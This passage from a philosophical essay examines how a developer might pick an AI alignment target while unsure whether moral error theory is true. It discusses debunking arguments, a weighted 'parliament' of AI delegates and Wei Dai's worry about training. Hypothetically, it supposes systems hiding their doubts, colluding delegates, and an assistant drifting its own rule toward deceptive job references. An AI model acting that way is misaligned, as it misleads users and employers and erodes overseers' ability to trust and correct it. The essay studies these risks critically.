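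Even if the company chooses Wren, Tom's description doesn't settle whether the assistant should correct the letter or decline to write it. The assistant will probably do what Wren usually does in the stories, whether that is finding a truthful alternative or declining. A model wrote those several thousand stories, and Tom may have read only a few, so nobody at the company may have made this choice.

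## Choosing a target without knowing whether error theory is true

Constructed standards, idealized users, fair agreements and written characters are all substitutes for moral truth, and a developer needs a substitute only if there is no moral truth. Most metaethicists lean toward moral realism, so it would be odd for her to be certain that error theory is correct. She still has to train the assistant while uncertain. She could bet that there are moral truths, reasoning that nothing would matter otherwise. She could also keep a constructed target as a fallback, or give several views some influence over the target.

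### Betting on moral truth

According to the argument for betting, a developer should aim at moral truth even if she thinks it very unlikely to exist. If there are moral truths, it matters enormously whether powerful AI systems follow them. If there are none, nothing matters morally, so she has lost nothing by aiming at them.

A modest error theorist denies that the developer has nothing to lose if there are no moral truths. The developer would still want her friends to live and employers to trust her assistant's letters, so by her own standards she would lose something if her bet sacrificed those things.

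One imagined dialogue shows how much could be lost. Bob has built a safe superintelligent AI and asks it to do whatever is truly good, in a sense that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. The AI tells him that these words don't refer to anything definite, and offers to work out what he would value after long reflection. Bob declines because he might be biased. The AI puts the chance that his idea makes sense at 0.2%, and Bob, pleased that it is so high, wants to stake everything on it. The AI warns him that it would spend most of the universe's resources investigating what he could mean, and might end up maximizing something like complexity or entropy. Bob could insist that goodness must involve the wellbeing of sentient creatures, but then he would be relying on his own intuitions, which he had hoped to avoid.

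This is a good reply to someone who would bet at any odds, but it works less well against a more moderate gambler. Suppose a bet on moral truth gains one unit if there are moral truths and loses one if there aren't, and the developer cares K times as much about the first case. If p is the probability that there are moral truths, she should bet when pK is greater than 1 − p. K has to exceed 499 if p is 0.2%, but only about 2.3 if p is 30%. K compares moral truth with people's ordinary aims. The two have no common scale, so nobody can measure K, and the developer has to choose it.

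A moderate gambler also doesn't have to stake everything. She could try to avoid catastrophes and give people a few decades or centuries to study the question, which many antirealists would support for their own reasons. *Moral realism and AI alignment* argues that even people who reject realism should want some researchers to pursue alignment work inspired by it, because that work could bypass some of the philosophical disagreement.

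Even if there are moral truths, the bet doesn't give the developer a training target. Spizzirri (2026) points out in *The Specification Trap* that realists disagree radically about which moral claims are true, and that the developer couldn't tell whether her target matched the facts or just a biased sample of human behavior. The system also might not adopt the right values on its own. Sekatskaya argues that if realism is true and an AI is a genuine moral agent, it will follow objective values whether or not its designers want it to, but Dung's paperclip maximizer could know every moral truth and have no motive to act on any of them.

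### Debunking and the fallback

A more cautious developer could aim for moral truth first and switch to a target based on people's attitudes if that proved hopeless. Dale and Saad examine this plan in light of *evolutionary debunking arguments*, which cast doubt on people's values by appealing to the origins of those values.

An example inspired by Joyce illustrates debunking. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have any justification for it, because the pill would have produced it either way. In a debunking argument, natural selection takes the place of the pill. People who cared about their children left more descendants, whether or not there is any moral truth about caring for children. Some debunking arguments target particular values, such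 as the desire for retribution or the preference for our own species, while others target all moral values.

Debunking implies that moral beliefs are unjustified, not that they are untrue, as error theory claims. But it makes the bet on moral truth look worse. If evolution shaped people's values without regard to the truth, a developer can't even make a reasonable guess at the right target. She could tell the system to follow whichever moral theory is true, but Dale and Saad reply that choosing this instruction is a value judgment, so the debunking argument applies to it too.

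Views that tie morality to people's attitudes seem to escape debunking. Dale and Saad compare them to etiquette. Showing that the rules about forks have a strange history wouldn't debunk them, because people's attitudes settle which fork is correct, and different attitudes would have made a different fork correct. Street argues for constructivism on this basis. A developer might therefore think that a constructed target is safe from debunking.

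Dale and Saad give two reasons to doubt this. One is that constructivists think morality depends on what people value, and they take this to be true however anyone feels about it. If evolution could distort people's moral beliefs, it could also have distorted their beliefs about what morality is, though it isn't clear that the distortion would favor constructivism. If Joyce is right that natural selection led people to see demands in the world that aren't there, it made them too ready to believe in realism.

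The other reason is that debunking can threaten particular moral claims even if morality depends on attitudes. Suppose that moral facts are whatever people would accept after reflecting with full information, and that a man believes wasting food is always wrong. He might give up this belief if he learned how evolution produced it, perhaps because his ancestors often went hungry. The evidence about evolution would then count against his belief by the constructivist's own standard. Dale and Saad add that some theories base ordinary moral talk on attitudes but try to keep its objective sound, and that these theories may be open to the same objections as realism.

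They also warn that a theory isn't true just because it is convenient. Realism might make alignment intractable and still be correct. An error theorist can adopt the fallback without making this mistake, because she doesn't claim that her target is morally true. But if her raters share the man's belief about food, she still has to decide whether to train on their present judgments or on better-informed ones. Carlsmith found no authoritative way to make that sort of choice.

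Debunking arguments could cause trouble even if they are all unsound, because a capable system may come across them after training and change its values. Dale and Saad think developers should prefer a system that changes its values too little to one that changes them too much. A safe system could become dangerous by responding badly to these arguments, but a good response wouldn't fix a system that was already dangerous. It would also be hard to teach a system which arguments to accept. A system that learns to reject prejudice against animals because it comes from tribal instincts might reject people's special concern for friends and family for the same reason.

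### A parliament of views

Dale and Saad themselves propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which acts only if enough members vote in favor. They hope that an argument that misleads one member will fail to persuade another, so that a bad argument leads to inaction, which people can correct later. Developers can replace members, and humans could keep a veto.

In the illustration, developers train three copies of GPT-4 to respond as a utilitarian, a deontologist (who judges acts by more than their results) and a defender of common sense. Testers show them invented evidence that evolution explains why people think early death is bad. The three then vote, as a parliament, on whether to kill a person, who doesn't exist, in return for a slightly larger budget. The parliament passes the test if at least one of them votes against.

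The approach doesn't suit situations where doing nothing is dangerous, such as driving a car on a highway. It also depends on members that think differently. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models from six labs a 42-question survey on human nature, knowledge, morality and the world. The models agreed on about half of the possible positions, and the researchers caution that the models share training data and methods. One bad argument might therefore persuade several of them.

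Dale and Saad don't assign weights to the members, but a developer could use weights to divide influence between views she is unsure about. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that there are moral truths and a 60% chance that error theory is correct, so she gives a delegate for moral truth 40% of the votes. A delegate for error theory would have nothing to vote for, so she has to decide what to do with the other 60%. If she leaves those votes unused, the delegate for moral truth decides everything, and she is back to the bet. She could instead give 35% to a delegate for what everyone affected would agree to and 25% to a delegate for the user's own values, but error theory doesn't support this split over any other.

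The parliament now considers the job reference. The delegate for moral truth follows the developer's best guess, which is that nobody should help a person who is trying to deceive someone. The delegates score each response from 0 to 10:

| Delegate | Weight | Letter as requested | Corrected letter | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral truth | 40% | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Agreement | 35% | 2 | 10 | 5 |
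| User's values | 25% | 10 | 6 | 0 |

If the delegate with the most votes decides, the assistant refuses. If the developer adds up the weighted scores, the corrected letter wins with 7.4, against 5.75 for refusal and 3.2 for the letter as requested. If any alternative to refusal needs two-thirds of the votes, the assistant refuses, because only 60% prefer the corrected letter. If the assistant does what the user asks unless all the delegates agree on a change, the user's delegate can keep the false claim in.

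Adding up the scores assumes that a 10 means the same thing to every delegate. The delegate for moral truth could object that much more is at stake if it is right. If the developer gives that delegate's scores slightly more than double weight, refusal wins. This is the problem of choosing K again, and Dale and Saad recognize that anyone who weighs theories this way has difficulty comparing values between them.

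The developer also has to decide whether the delegates may make deals. Suppose they vote by simple majority, and the user has also asked for the text about an imaginary burst pipe. The delegates for moral truth and agreement both oppose the text. Without deals, the assistant writes the corrected letter but not the text. But the delegate for moral truth may care more about references than about dinners, while the user's delegate cares more about the dinner. Together they have 65% of the votes, so they can agree to refuse the letter and write the text. The delegate for agreement then loses both votes, though it would have won both without the deal. Dale and Saad leave open whether to allow deals. They think debate and deals might make the parliament's decisions easier for people to follow, but could also allow members to collude.

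Under most of these rules, the assistant would at least leave the false claim out of the letter. So a developer can be quite unsure about the foundations of morality and still be fairly confident about what her assistant shouldn't write.

### Whether training favors antirealism

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about philosophical problems in AI, gives the developer a reason not to trust a very capable AI system to settle whether there are moral truths.

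Dai (2025), in *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, argues that because metaethics is unsolved, a competent thinker, human or artificial, should be unsure about the nature of values. Such a system can't be certain that it should serve humans, because if there are moral truths, they may conflict with what humans want. Training a system to be fully aligned with humans could therefore discourage it from reasoning well about philosophy. Dai thinks one plausible result is a system that firmly believes in moral antirealism, because on that view serving humans is at least not wrong. The system might instead express uncertainty about metaethics without applying it to its own values, or hide its doubts.

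Dai offers no experimental evidence, and antirealism isn't the only belief compatible with obedience. A system could just as easily come to believe that helping people is objectively right. Still, if training rewards a metaethical belief because of how it makes a system behave, the developer learns very little about metaethics from the system's report of that belief.

One respondent to Dai's post argues that a system can firmly want to stay open to human correction while being very unsure what is good. Dai answers that a competent system would be unsure about that aim too. Error theorists should have some sympathy with the respondent, since they think people can want things without believing they are right to want them. But a system that wants to be correctable now may not want this after much reflection.

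Another reply is to build a system that does what morality requires if realism is true and otherwise serves humanity. The developer then wouldn't need to know whether realism is true. But if Dai is right, training would bias the system toward concluding that realism is false, so it would end up serving humanity even if realism is true.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post proposes dividing the work among systems that do philosophical research, systems that plan on people's behalf, and tools that follow instructions. The research system might then reason more freely, because its conclusions wouldn't affect its obedience. But to train it, developers would still have to decide which philosophical answers to reward.

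There is little direct evidence about whether the effect Dai describes occurs. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that one of the questions their eight models disagreed on most was whether morality has a transcendent source. This is only weak evidence against a strong push in one direction, because many realists also deny that morality has a transcendent source. They also compared a Llama model before and after it was trained to be an assistant. The later version described the world as less good, less safe and less alive. Such training can evidently change what a model says about the world in general, but the comparison didn't include questions about morality.

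A better test would ask the same model metaethical questions before and after alignment training. It would have to vary the wording, because models' answers are easy to shift. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the models a 171-word prompt about mindfulness and care, more than half of the positions in their survey shifted, and the models became more likely to endorse the view that truth is relative.

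### What would count as an improvement

A developer who can't yet settle whether error theory is true could plan to revise her target as she learns more. Spizzirri thinks she will need to revise it even if she adopts a constructivist procedure instead of a fixed list of values. Someone has to specify the procedure, and Korsgaard, Scanlon and Habermas each do so differently. Data about people's behavior can't show which of them is right. A procedure may also give different results once AI has transformed the world in which people apply it.

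Spizzirri calls a specification *closed* if it stops changing in response to what it governs. He thinks closed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor, but not for systems that act on their own and change the world. For example, developers might train an assistant to get users' consent, by which they mean explicit approval. Users then grow so attached to the assistant that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. They have consented in the developers' sense, but perhaps not in the sense that now matters. Retraining the assistant every month wouldn't be enough for Spizzirri, because each round would give it another fixed target. He wants a system that can also revise the concepts it uses to interpret its target. He claims that the known closed specifications share this weakness, but not that he has proved every closed specification must fail.

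His remedy is to keep the system connected to the ongoing human practice of moral reasoning. He says this doesn't require moral truths, so an error theorist can adopt it. But a practice can get worse as well as better, and the error theorist needs some way to tell which is happening.

Spizzirri lists signs that an AI system is revising its values well, and a developer who doesn't know whether error theory is true can still use most of them. She can check whether the system keeps its commitments in unfamiliar situations, whether it notices that "consent" has come to cover two different things, and whether it resists manipulation. But Spizzirri also wants the system's values to develop toward "genuinely moral structure", and if no moral claim is true, no such structure exists. He compares the process to raising children, since psychologists can distinguish healthy from unhealthy moral development,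 but they do so by standards that adults already hold.

Suppose the developer lets her assistant revise its own rule for job references. At first it leaves out false claims. Users keep asking for them, so it begins to allow small exaggerations, and other companies' assistants do the same. Two years later, employers expect exaggeration and discount the letters they read. A truthful letter now makes an applicant look weak, and most people say inventing a team of five is normal. The assistant's rule still matches common practice, but its own letters helped change that practice.

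The new rule doesn't correct a factual mistake, because employers did rely on references under the old rule. Both rules are consistent. People approve of the new one, but a process can produce approval of its own results, as brainwashing does. The clearest objection is that the assistant has got worse by the developer's original aim, which was for employers to be able to rely on the letters.

A commenter replying to Dai suggests judging changes in a similar way. The commenter thinks that moral progress should develop faithfully from where a person started, and not just be something the person endorses afterward. The commenter imagines having grown up believing that slavery was natural, and expects that at least some versions of that person would have come to reject it in a way that was true to who they had been. That may be right about many people, but a slaveholder with sufficiently consistent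 values might never have changed his mind. An error theorist can still call abolition an improvement by her own standards and by those of the people it freed, but she can't say that the slaveholder missed a moral fact.

The developer therefore has to hold some aim fixed while she judges whether a change is improvement or drift. She can reconsider that aim later in light of her other aims, but she can't reconsider all of them at once. Spizzirri sees a related risk that the standards people use to monitor an open system could themselves become closed. But if the developer had told her assistant only to follow current practice, she would have no basis for objecting to the letters it now writes.
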